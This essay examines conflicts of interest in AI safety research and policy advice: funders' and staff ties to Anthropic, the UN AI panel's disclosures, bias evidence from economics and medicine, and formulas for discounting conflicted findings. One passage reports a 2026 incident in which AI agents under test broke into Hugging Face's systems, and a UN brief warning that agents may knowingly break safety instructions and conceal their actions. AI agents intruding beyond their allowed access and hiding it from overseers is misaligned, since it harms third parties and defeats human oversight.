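Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for AI safety. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates the safety practices of AI companies and regularly puts Anthropic first. If that is right, an early investor in one of the rated companies is paying for the ratings. The ratings do not look biased towards Anthropic, however, since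 according to the newsletter SaferAI has repeatedly lowered the company's score, most recently to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The newsletter isn't a reliable source for figures, as it gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011.

Anthropic's founders and staff may soon be larger donors than any of these. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company, and Transformer used this to calculate that the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion at the February 2026 valuation. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever distributed, though it is a paper value that changes with the share price.

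Other employees have made pledges too. One of them, who had made a legally binding pledge of half their shares, explained the company's matching terms in the discussion of Carlsmith's move. The company adds three dollars for each dollar that early employees give, on up to half of their shares. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter.

Giving shares away reduces a conflict of interest but doesn't end it. A founder who keeps a fifth of a 1.8% stake would still own shares worth more than $1 billion at that valuation. The founder also still has an interest in the value of the pledged shares, because a donor who wants to cure a disease or prevent a catastrophe has more money to give if the company prospers. Someone who cares little for luxury may find this incentive harder to resist than personal wealth, because the motive is good.

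### Karnofsky's family tie

Family ties can affect a household's income and loyalties, but they seldom appear on a CV. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. In 2023, when he was preparing to work on safety standards for AI companies, a reader of his plans asked how he would handle this potential conflict of interest. The reader added that Open Philanthropy, under Karnofsky's leadership, had decided in 2017 to stop publishing most disclosures about relationships between its staff and the people it funded.

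Karnofsky replied that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though not in a legally binding way. She had pledged none of her shares in OpenAI, where she used to work. He said he often mentioned the conflict at the start of meetings if he was not sure everyone knew about it. He wrote that the conflict might restrict him to giving advice without formal power, or that he might decide he could not work on the subject at all. He also pointed out that much of the advice on safety standards would come from employees of AI companies, whose conflict was more direct than his. He did not think anyone could or should exclude them from the discussion.

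He has since become one of those employees. According to Transformer, by early 2026 he had led the work on a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models. His conflict of interest is now greater than in 2023, but it's easier to see because his job title reveals most of it.

### Staff donations to outside reviewers

The new policy recommends that AI companies ask independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky himself pointed out that many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety charities and could become major donors to the organisations that might do the reviewing. A charity hoping for such donations would benefit if Anthropic's shares rose in value, even though it owned none.

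Charities differ in how they handle donations from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has usually been stricter than this and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, does accept money from large AI companies. Three other research charities, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had published no policy on donations from the companies' employees. Gifts from ordinary employees are the easiest to overlook, because they come from private individuals and a charity may have no reason to ask where a donor works.

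Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The accusation is hard to assess. Elmore has a stake too, since her group was turned down, and Coefficient Giving may have refused because it thought the campaign unwise. Many grantmakers, charity staff and Anthropic employees hold similar views about AI, so they would probably support similar projects even if none of them owned shares in the company.

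### Criticism from donors and staff

Donors can reply that they also pay for criticism, and company employees can reply that they voice it themselves. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote that the technology it was building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He added that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

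Critics have received money as well. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs political candidates who want AI safety regulation, and Anthropic employees gave about $400,000 to the campaigns of four such politicians. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article discloses this where it introduces Coefficient Giving, before describing the complaints against it, so readers know of the tie when they reach those complaints.

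All this makes it hard to believe that industry money simply buys silence, but it doesn't show that the money has no effect. A warning about every AI company does little harm to one company's shareholders, because its rivals face the same warning. Rules that bind the whole industry may even benefit a company that already follows most of them. A harder test would be a finding that forced the donors' own company to stop selling a product while its competitors kept selling theirs. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he expected Anthropic's employees to honour most of their pledges, and that he would be very enthusiastic if they spent the money on improving their own industry. But he thought that paying people to hold you accountable was always risky, and that donors would struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide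 accountability.

### Undisclosed ties in an article on AI policy

Disclosure matters most when experts advise governments, as economists did when they testified to Congress. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. It argued that lawmakers should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose; it listed only their universities. One of the five was the vice-president of AI research at Meta. The others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl, all companies that AI regulation might affect.

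A note added to the article in October 2024 states that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the piece expressed only their personal views. This is the closest thing to a reply, but it is a weak one because it doesn't identify which authors have ties or to which companies. A reader who wanted to know whether any author was a senior Meta employee would still have to search for all 17 names.

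Casper and colleagues go too far in calling the ties "conveniently hidden". Company founders are easy to look up, and nobody had tried to conceal these ties. But that is a weak defence, as was Hal Scott's similar defence of his seat on Lazard's board, because a legislator's assistant with an hour to read about AI policy will not check the authors' other jobs.

The ties also do not prove that the argument was wrong or that the companies inspired it. Twelve of the article's authors have no undisclosed ties on Casper and colleagues' list. The article also called for incident reporting and for research into whether companies should have to be more transparent, neither of which obviously benefits the industry. Casper and colleagues were arguing for earlier regulation, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in the article, but their count does not depend on their opinions and anyone can repeat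 it.

### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel on AI

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises governments but makes no rules. In March the members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict.

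Some of the UN AI panel members' ties to industry were public from the start. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* reported that the nominees included Joelle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds. Governments had disagreed over how much influence they should have on the panel, but agreed much more widely on keeping it independent of large technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They nevertheless appointed two of those companies' employees. The EU (2025) set a stricter rule for its own scientific panel on AI, whose experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or models.

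Besides complaints about company ties, the appointments drew an objection from Ukraine, which abstained from the vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine's representative said that the expert nominated by Russia helped run a leading state-owned bank, and called this a potential conflict of interest.

In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers of the panel's first report could not check its members' interests. The report named the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It did not give the amounts or conditions of the funding, or include declarations of interest by individual members. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was "not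 evidence of capture". Among other international bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee review declarations in confidence.

Tucker and colleagues disclosed that one of them, Dignum, had sat on the UN body that first proposed the panel. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, added that it too had received money from the Omidyar Network.

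On 21 September 2026 the panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings. The most immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

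Four days later, the British outlet Byline Times published Nafeez Ahmed's investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

That word may be less of a concession than it seems, since it would be hard to assemble a body of 40 AI experts without a single conflict of interest. The important question is whether the UN knew about the conflicts and addressed them. Kahl, writing two months later, says the UN assessed declarations before nominating the candidates and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal, where a member stays out of a particular discussion. Kahl presents this as an example of how to handle conflicts well.

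Even so, Kahl's account and the complaint by Tucker and colleagues can both be right. The members told the UN about their interests, but readers did not learn of them from the panel's report. Frederic Mishkin's declaration to the Federal Reserve had the same limitation.

The September brief criticised OpenAI strongly, which is some evidence against the idea that the donors had made the panel less critical. The evidence is weak partly because an investor in Anthropic loses nothing when experts criticise OpenAI, although the panel's concerns about training methods apply to Anthropic too. The brief also came from the whole panel, so readers can't tell from it how any one member's ties affected the text.

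A further difficulty arises when one expert holds several posts. Kahl's example is Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. In 2025 the government gave a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The government said that the report's chair needed writers and researchers and that Mila could employ them. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which funds a research project he leads at LawZero, his non-profit organisation. The government announced both roles, and Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio. Each institution normally checks only its own decision, so Kahl asks whether anyone has considered how the roles affect one another.

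In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government, among other things, what interests the advisory board's members had declared and when they had to withdraw from a discussion. A minister answered that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the board had no part in choosing which projects to fund. The answer did not mention declared interests or the rules for withdrawing.

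## Whether ties change what researchers find

Testing whether ties change findings requires many studies of the same question, some by people with a stake in the answer and some by people without. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein had only three economists in their group without ties. Other researchers have made larger comparisons of studies on executive pay, central banks' bond purchases, government spending and medicine. In economics, the differences are uncertain and have several possible causes. The evidence is stronger in medicine, where the size of the difference seems to depend on how much freedom researchers have in designing a study.

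### Zingales's argument about capture

Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, asked why the incentives that lead to the capture of regulators would not work on economists too.

He starts with careers. An economist who thinks chief executives earn too much is a less attractive candidate for a company's board. Economists can also work as expert witnesses for either side of a lawsuit, but testifying for companies pays better. The defendants are usually rich companies with a lot to lose, while plaintiffs' lawyers often pay the costs themselves and recover them only if they win. Lawyers want experts who have never contradicted themselves, so an economist who hopes for such work has a reason to take the same position in every academic paper, whatever the data show.

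Access to data has a similar effect. A private dataset can make a researcher's career, and companies prefer to share data with people they trust. A colleague of Zingales who had written very favourably about payday loans got the chance to run a field study with a payday lender. The company had no say over her conclusions, but an embarrassing result might have kept her from working with payday lenders again. Published studies of payday loans will therefore tend to be favourable, even though nobody did anything improper.

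Zingales also quotes Louis Wells of Harvard Business School, who wrote a teaching case from public sources about a dispute over Enron's investment in India. The company complained, and Wells eventually replaced his case with a shortened version of a colleague's. Wells found the new case more informative, but cases of that type need the company's approval before release.

The argument about journals is more speculative. Economists can submit a paper to only one journal at a time, and reviews are slow and go through several rounds. If an editor asks for a slightly softer conclusion in the last round, an assistant professor about to come up for tenure will probably agree. Other authors learn what the journal likes and adjust their papers before submitting them. Zingales worried that editors who sit on company boards, or would like to, may all be inclined to favour business, though he was confident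 that nobody directly presses them to do so.

He did not think that capture was complete. Tenure removes some of the pressure, and public data remove more. Economists who write for a wide audience, such as Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman, may face the opposite pressure, because many readers enjoy seeing business criticised.

### Papers on executive pay

Zingales tested his argument on papers about executive pay, a subject on which economists disagree. He took the 150 most downloaded papers from before 2008 on SSRN, an online archive of research papers, and dropped a few surveys, which left 144. He classified the papers himself from their abstracts. About 15% concluded that pay levels were justified or too low, 21% concluded that they were too high, and the others took no side. Papers in three leading economics journals were much more likely than the rest to defend current pay.

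That result is very fragile because it rests on only three papers from those journals, or 2% of the sample. Two of the three defended pay levels, compared with about 12% of the papers that had not appeared in any of the journals he examined. If one of those two had reached a different conclusion, he would have had little to report. The 16 papers in finance journals did not clearly lean either way, although finance is the field with the closest ties to business.

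Among papers with similar numbers of downloads, those that defended pay levels had about 78 more citations (the sample average was 83). But papers that called pay excessive did not have fewer citations than the rest. Zingales also found that 19% of papers with at least one business school author defended pay levels, compared with 8% of other papers. Papers without a business school author were more likely to call pay excessive, but much of that difference came from about ten papers co-written by the law professor Lucian Bebchuk, a critic of pay levels.

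Zingales's most direct evidence comes from a panel of senior economists whom the University of Chicago polls on policy questions. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that the typical chief executive is paid more than they add to the company's value. Zingales does not say how many panel members had served on boards. Companies may also invite economists who already think well of executives. He replies that economists would not accept this defense from a regulator, since rewarding friendly opinions gives everyone a reason to hold them. That is a fair point about incentives, but it does not show that any board member changed their mind.

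### Central banks' studies of their own policy

After 2008, central banks bought huge amounts of bonds to revive their economies, a policy known as quantitative easing. Their own economists produced much of the research on whether it worked. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compared this research with the work of outside academics. They searched for every study that estimated the policy's effect on output or prices in the United States, the United Kingdom or the euro area, and found 54, by 116 authors. About 60% of them worked mainly for a central bank.

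The table gives the average effect at its peak. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce it.

| Finding | Studies with a central bank author | Studies without one |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Rise in output for purchases worth 1% of GDP | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Rise in prices | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Rise in prices for purchases worth 1% of GDP | 0.24% | 0.05% |
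| Share with a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Share with a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts. They favoured a different type of economic model, but the gap remained after Fabo and colleagues accounted for this.

To see whether careers might explain the gap, the team looked up the central bank authors' later jobs. They ranked job titles on a six-point scale and found that authors who had reported larger effects on output did better in their next career move. An estimate one standard deviation above the average was associated with a gain of about half a rank, roughly half the step from economist to senior economist. This result is based on only 33 author-paper pairs. It disappears if the sample includes authors with no recorded career move within five years, and the team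 found no such link for estimates of the effect on prices. Hard-working staff who are loyal to the bank might also earn promotion for other reasons.

Finally, the team surveyed heads of research at 54 central banks, and 24 replied. Managers reviewed every research paper before release at nine of those 24 banks, and often did so at five more. Managers assigned topics at least sometimes at 17 banks, and the bank's board was at least sometimes involved in approving papers at eight. University economists face almost no oversight of this kind. But a manager's comments may simply improve a paper, and most of the banks that replied were not the ones whose economists had written the 54 studies.

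Fabo and colleagues did not conclude that central bank research was biased. They wrote that academics might be the ones who were wrong, and that central banks had expertise and a reputation to protect. They also looked for signs that central bankers favoured their own bank's programme and found none, though few of the studies covered more than one country.

### The dispute over outliers

*Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (Weale and Wieladek, 2023) challenged the statistics behind the comparison. Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek had both worked at the Bank of England, and they disclosed that the sample included their own work. Fabo and colleagues had used ordinary regression, which fits a line by minimizing the squared errors, so an estimate four times as far from the line as another counts 16 times as much. A few central bank studies had reported very large effects, and Weale and Wieladek suspected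 that these accounted for the gap.

Weale and Wieladek repeated the analysis with two methods that give less weight to extreme values. For purchases worth 1% of GDP, the gap in the peak effect on output was 0.16 percentage points with ordinary regression, but 0.06 with one of these methods and 0.02 with the other. The gap in the effect on prices fell from 0.20 to 0.10 and 0.06. None of these smaller gaps was statistically significant. Weale and Wieladek report that the findings on language and careers still held, but their article gives no figures for either.

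The original team replied to an earlier version of this critique in a paper with the same main title as their first, *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues, 2023). They saw no reason to play down the extreme estimates, which were not data errors. Most came from papers in respectable journals, one paper had 741 citations, and senior central bankers had quoted several of them in speeches. They argued that someone who studies earthquakes would not ignore the big ones. They also compared low, middling and high estimates separately. Central bankers' estimates were larger at every level, with the widest gap among the highest estimates, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

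Both sides have a point. If policymakers rely on a handful of very optimistic papers, it matters that central bankers wrote them. But the influence of those papers is not evidence that the typical central bank study is too optimistic, and 54 studies are too few to settle whether it is. Three of the reply's four authors had posts at central banks, so their ties gave them little reason to criticize central bank research, while Weale and Wieladek had more reason to defend it.

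Every central bank study found a statistically significant effect on output, while only half of the academic studies did. This is the clearest of the findings that still stand, and a few extreme estimates could not produce it. Part of the difference may arise because central bankers seem to have been less likely to use the strictest common test of significance, which is itself a choice that a researcher with a stake in the result can make in good faith. The findings on more favourable language and the link with promotion also still stand, though the evidence on promotion was thin from the start.

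### Government grants and fiscal multipliers

A fiscal multiplier measures how much a country's output changes for each extra dollar of government spending or tax cuts. A large multiplier is an argument for spending more, so one might expect government-funded studies to find larger ones. *Biases in fiscal multiplier estimates* (Asatryan, Havlik and colleagues, 2020) tested this on more than 1,000 estimates from 104 studies.

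The 30 studies that acknowledged a grant of any kind found multipliers about 0.28 higher than the others, against a sample average of 0.85. The gap shrank to 0.18 when the comparison allowed for differences between the authors' countries. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2024) later cited this analysis as showing that government-financed research finds multipliers 33% larger. That percentage matches the 0.28 gap as a share of the 0.85 average, but the gap is for all grants, including those from private foundations.

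The results are less consistent when funders are separated by type. Studies with grants from national science agencies found much larger multipliers, and those with grants from private foundations or research institutes found smaller ones. Both results fit the idea that studies tend to find what their funders prefer. But grants directly from a government or ministry, where political pressure should be strongest, made no statistically significant difference. Working for a government institution or a central bank made no significant difference either.

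Asatryan and colleagues found that the multipliers researchers reported were more clearly linked to their national backgrounds and beliefs than to their funding. Economists who worked or had studied in countries with high public spending mostly reported larger multipliers, and those who favoured free markets reported smaller ones. The link with where economists had studied was much weaker in teams whose members came from different countries. In a 2019 working paper of the same title, the team had given donors' interests as much weight as national background. In the published article, they more accurately describe the support for a funding effect as weak.

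### Sponsored medical studies

Medicine has far more evidence, because researchers there have studied company sponsorship for decades. Barrios, Zingales and colleagues gathered it to check whether readers' distrust of conflicted papers was reasonable. They searched leading medical journals, used an AI model to narrow the results and read the remaining articles themselves. This left 53 articles on whether studies with industry funding, or with authors who had a financial interest in a drug, were more likely to favour the company.

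They report the answer as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that half of all independent studies favour the drug.

| Type of study | Odds ratio | Sponsored studies that favour the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |
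| Studies of cost-effectiveness | 2.09 | 68% |
| Reviews of earlier meta-analyses | 1.37 | 58% |
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| All types together | 1.39 | 58% |

Barrios and colleagues write that sponsored studies are 1.4 times more likely to favour the sponsor. That overstates their overall finding, since a rise from 50% to 58% makes a favourable result about 1.16 times as likely.

The figure of 22.4 for observational studies, in which researchers analyse what happened to patients without assigning treatments, also needs caution. The overall ratio, which gives most weight to the most precise estimates, is close to the ratio for trials, so the estimates for observational studies must have been imprecise. It is safer to conclude that sponsorship matters more in observational studies than in trials, without relying on the exact figure.

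There is good reason to expect this pattern, because researchers have more choices to make in an observational study than in a randomised trial. In a trial, patients are assigned to the drug or the comparison group at random, and researchers usually have to register their main outcome and method of analysis before they see any results. In an observational study, they can choose which patients to include, what to compare them with, how long to follow them and which other differences to adjust for, and each choice may be defensible.

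Suppose a drug does nothing, but any single analysis has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. A researcher who can try 20 independent analyses, instead of having to commit to one, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that shows a benefit. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. This can happen without cheating, because someone who expects the drug to work may stop looking once the result seems right and keep checking for mistakes when it doesn't.

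Sponsors can still influence a randomised trial, for example by choosing a weak treatment to compare the drug with. They may also pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. This selection could easily account for the gap of six percentage points in trials, but it is a less convincing explanation for a much wider gap in observational studies.

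### Other explanations

Shared beliefs could produce many of the same differences without any pressure from an employer. Economists who believe in active policy may choose to work at central banks, where colleagues who agree with them comment on their drafts. Fabo and colleagues say they have no evidence for or against this explanation.

The leaders of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, publicly opposed quantitative easing. If researchers follow their managers, Bundesbank staff should have found smaller effects than other central bankers did. They did so for output, where their estimates were on average 0.88 percentage points below academics' estimates, while other central banks' estimates were above the academics'. However, only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output. The result could also reflect national background, which Asatryan and colleagues found matters, because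 German economists are often sceptical of this kind of policy wherever they work.

People inside an institution may also reach different findings because they know more. Central bankers understand their own policy well, and company directors see how firms set pay. Fabo and colleagues found no sign that central bank papers were of higher quality, judging by where they appeared, and the gap in findings was much the same among published papers alone. Zingales noted that panel members who had served on boards were no more confident in their answers than other members. That is only weak evidence that they didn't know more, because people who know a subject well are often aware of how much they don't know.

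AI company staff can see much that outsiders cannot, so if the two groups' findings differ, better information is harder to rule out as the reason. The difference alone would not show which group was biased.

A whole profession can also make the same mistake. In *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of the Economics Profession*, Colander, Goldberg and colleagues (2009) argued that economists missed the 2008 crisis because of the models they had learned to use. A typical model treated the economy as a single rational person who understood how everything worked. With only one actor, such a model could not show one bank's failure causing others to fail. The mathematics made it hard to relax these assumptions, so young economists who wanted to publish worked on problems that the models could handle. Colander and colleagues also believed that the experts who built models for pricing derivatives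 knew the models' weaknesses but did not consider it their job to warn the public.

Their account is argued rather than measured, but it leads to a different prediction. If ties were the main problem, economists without them should have been noticeably more alert to the danger, whereas if everyone used the same models, both groups should have missed it. The very similar scores for financial reform among the 19 prominent economists fit the second prediction better, though that comparison was far too small to settle the question. The two causes may also have worked together through industrial selection, if financial firms hired and funded economists whose models already made derivatives look safe.

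### Where AI safety research leaves room for judgement

AI safety studies vary as much as medical studies do in how many choices they leave to researchers. If a test has fixed questions and a computer marks the answers, researchers have little to decide once the test is chosen. An experiment is similar to a drug trial if it randomly gives some volunteers an AI model and others only a search engine, and the researchers choose in advance which outcome to measure.

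A search for dangerous abilities leaves much more room for judgment. The testers decide how long to keep trying, which tools to give the model and how close to success counts as a warning sign. Sloppy work tends to miss dangerous abilities, which produces the reassuring result that a company selling the model would prefer. In a drug trial, by contrast, sloppy work can easily hurt the sponsor by hiding a real benefit.

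Researchers have even more discretion when they interpret why a model acted as it did (for example, whether it deceived its users or made an honest mistake), judge whether a system is safe enough to release, or make forecasts about systems that do not yet exist. Asatryan and colleagues chose to study fiscal multipliers partly because economists have so much freedom in modelling them, and there are even fewer agreed methods for answering these AI questions.

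None of the estimates from economics or medicine can be used as an estimate of bias in AI safety research. Central banks are the closest parallel, since their staff evaluate their employer's own policy and managers often review the drafts. But central bankers do not own shares in their bank, so the bias could be larger at AI companies. It could also be smaller, because many AI safety researchers joined a company when they were already worried about its technology. A direct estimate would require company staff and outsiders to answer the same question about the same models many times. Even with 54 studies of a single policy, economists could not agree on how much insiders' and outsiders' findings differed.

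## How much less a conflicted finding should count

Readers have to decide how far to believe a finding when the author has a stake in it, even without a direct estimate of bias in AI safety research. Giving the finding less weight avoids both trusting it too much and wasting evidence that may be sound. Barrios and colleagues tried to work out how much less it should count by combining a formula for the effect of bias with a survey of how far people's trust falls when they learn of a conflict of interest. The formula is a good way to think about the problem, but the survey's percentages are much less reliable.

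### Post-study probability

Ioannidis (2005) made the formula well known in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, an essay mainly about medicine. It gives the post-study probability, which is the probability that a finding is true once a study has reported it. Without bias, this depends on three numbers. The prior probability, p, is how likely the claim was before the study. Statistical power, w, is the chance that the study detects an effect that exists. The false-positive rate, a, is the chance that it reports an effect that does not exist. The post-study probability is then the share of reported effects that are real:

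P = wp / [wp + a(1 − p)]

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true, so p is 0.2. With power of 0.8, they detect 160 of the true claims. With a false-positive rate of 0.05, they also report 40 of the 800 false ones. Of their 200 findings, 160 are true, so P is 0.80.

Bias adds a fourth number, u. This is the share of studies that would honestly have found nothing but report an effect anyway, because of choices in design, analysis or presentation. Ioannidis expected financial interests to raise u, along with researchers' attachment to their own theories. With bias, the formula becomes:

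P(biased) = [w + (1 − w)u]p / {[w + (1 − w)u]p + [a + (1 − a)u](1 − p)}

If u is 0.3, researchers report 30% of the 40 true claims they would have missed and 30% of the 760 false claims they would have rejected:

| | Without bias | With bias (u = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| True claims reported | 160 | 172 |
| False claims reported | 40 | 268 |
| Post-study probability | 80% | 39% |

Barrios and colleagues define the conflict-of-interest discount as the proportion of a finding's value lost to bias, or 1 − P(biased)/P. Here the discount is 1 − 0.39/0.80, or about 51%.

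This definition discounts very biased work too little. A study that would report an effect whatever the data showed gives readers no information and leaves them at the prior of 20%, yet its discount is only 75%. Another measure of the loss is how much a finding changes a reader's belief. The unbiased finding raises that belief by 60 percentage points and the biased one by 19, a loss of 68%.

In a critique of the essay, Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that even a small u removes most of a study's evidential weight. The example supports their objection, since an unbiased finding multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, but a finding with a u of only 0.1 multiplies them by less than 6. Ioannidis (2007) replied that bias limits how credible a finding can be, however small the study's other errors. With a u of 0.3 and a prior of 0.2, the claim can be at most 45% likely to be true.

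That ceiling is realistic if bias changes the same share of results however clear the data are. Bias usually changes fewer results when the data are clear, because researchers can convince themselves of a borderline result more easily than one the data plainly contradict. A smaller u is therefore more reasonable when the evidence is overwhelming or the method leaves researchers few choices.

### A finding that an AI system is safe

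Most of Ioannidis's examples are claims that something has an effect. He also described "reverse bias", in which researchers miss or bury real findings, and thought it was probably less common. Reverse bias is the main worry in safety testing, because the company would prefer a reassuring result.

The same formula works if the finding is that a system is safe. Then p is the prior probability that the system is safe, w is the chance that an honest test clears a safe system, and a is the chance that an honest test clears a dangerous one. The bias, u, is the chance that a tester with a stake reports that the system is safe when an honest test would not have cleared it.

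*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives two reasons, corresponding to a and u, why AI companies' internal evaluations tend to fall short. Companies cannot fully anticipate the risks of their own systems, so even an honest tester will miss some dangers. Companies may also press safety teams to narrow a test or approve a system early to meet a launch date, which raises u. Better methods would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. Selective reporting can also raise u, because a company could test honestly and then leave out the worst result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively in model cards, the documents that describe a model and its risks.

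Suppose that 900 of 1,000 systems are safe, and that an honest test clears 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the dangerous ones. It clears 820 systems, of which 10 (1.2%) are dangerous. With u at 0.3, testers clear 874, of which 37 (4.2%) are dangerous. The probability that a cleared system is safe falls only from 98.8% to 95.8%, a discount of 3%, but the probability that it is dangerous more than triples. These inputs are invented, but they show that a small discount can hide a large relative increase in the probability of danger. For a safety finding, the remaining probability of danger matters much more than the discount.

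A company's warning about its own product needs no discount for the company's interest in selling it, provided that bias suppresses false alarms and real ones equally often. In this example, an honest tester warns about 90 safe systems and 90 dangerous ones, and a biased tester warns about 63 of each. Bias reduces the number of warnings, but half of them are still correct.

The formula also assumes that every claim is either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this assumption. An AI system can be safe for some uses and not for others, so the formula suits general claims of safety less well than narrow claims, such as the claim that a model cannot carry out a particular type of cyberattack.

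### What readers already suspect

Nobody can observe u directly, so Barrios and colleagues inferred the discount from how far people's trust falls when they learn of a conflict. That fall understates the discount, because readers who know conflicts are common already trust every paper a little less.

If r is the proportional fall in trust and f is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, then:

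Discount = r / [1 − f(1 − r)]

Suppose trust in a paper falls by 30% when readers learn it is conflicted, and they expected 59% of papers to be conflicted. The discount relative to an unconflicted paper is then 0.3 / (1 − 0.59 × 0.7), or about 51%. This matches the earlier example, where the post-study probability is 39% for conflicted papers and 80% for the rest. A reader who expects 59% of papers to be conflicted starts with an average of 56%. Learning that a paper is conflicted lowers this to 39%, a fall of 30%, but 39% is 51% lower than the 80% for an unconflicted paper.

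The 59% came from articles published in 2022 and 2023 in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. It included papers that used confidential data, which made up 41% of the total. For an April 2025 revision, Barrios and colleagues counted again, using articles from 2019 to 2023 and different rules for what counts as a conflict, and got 39%. The average discount also fell to 39%, from 49% (or 53% under a broader definition of a conflict), even though the survey answers had not changed.

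Stucke and Bentley also asked in ProMarket how anyone could estimate the expected share of conflicted papers. Even an exact count of those papers would not show what share readers expect. Most survey respondents were ordinary Americans, few of whom can have known even roughly how many economics papers involve a conflict.

The problem would be worse for papers by AI company staff, because readers already know who employs them. A survey might find almost no fall in trust even if readers were already discounting these papers heavily.

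### The survey

In September and October 2023, Barrios and colleagues surveyed leading economists, other economists and the American public. They reached 3,051 leading economists, most of them members of two selective research networks, and 18% responded. They also reached 12,336 other economists, of whom 8% responded. The polling company YouGov provided a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. After the team dropped people who failed an attention check, 469 leading economists, 777 other economists and 1,280 members of the public remained.

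Each person read nine short vignettes in random order, seven about economics and two about science. Each vignette described a finding, such as that chief executives are underpaid, and people said how much they believed it. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust. They had read in the introduction that all the articles were high quality and had appeared in a respected journal. The author had disclosed the conflict in nearly every case, so people had no reason to suspect concealment.

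People answered in words, which the team converted to percentages of its own choosing. "Somewhat undermines my trust" became a 20% fall and "seriously undermines" became 50%. An AI model, GPT-4 Omni, converted the same phrases to 50% and 75%. The ranking of the conflicts is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

For the economics vignettes, trust fell by 30% on average, with falls of 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. The table shows the discounts the team calculated for several types of conflict. The 2024 column assumes that readers expected 59% of papers to be conflicted. The 2025 column uses a separate, much lower estimate of how common each type of conflict is, but its average uses the overall figure of 39%.

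| Conflict of interest | Fall in trust | Discount (2024) | Discount (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider can review the paper and control its findings | 52% | 72% | 58% |
| Author is seeking a seat on a company board | 42% | 64% | 47% |
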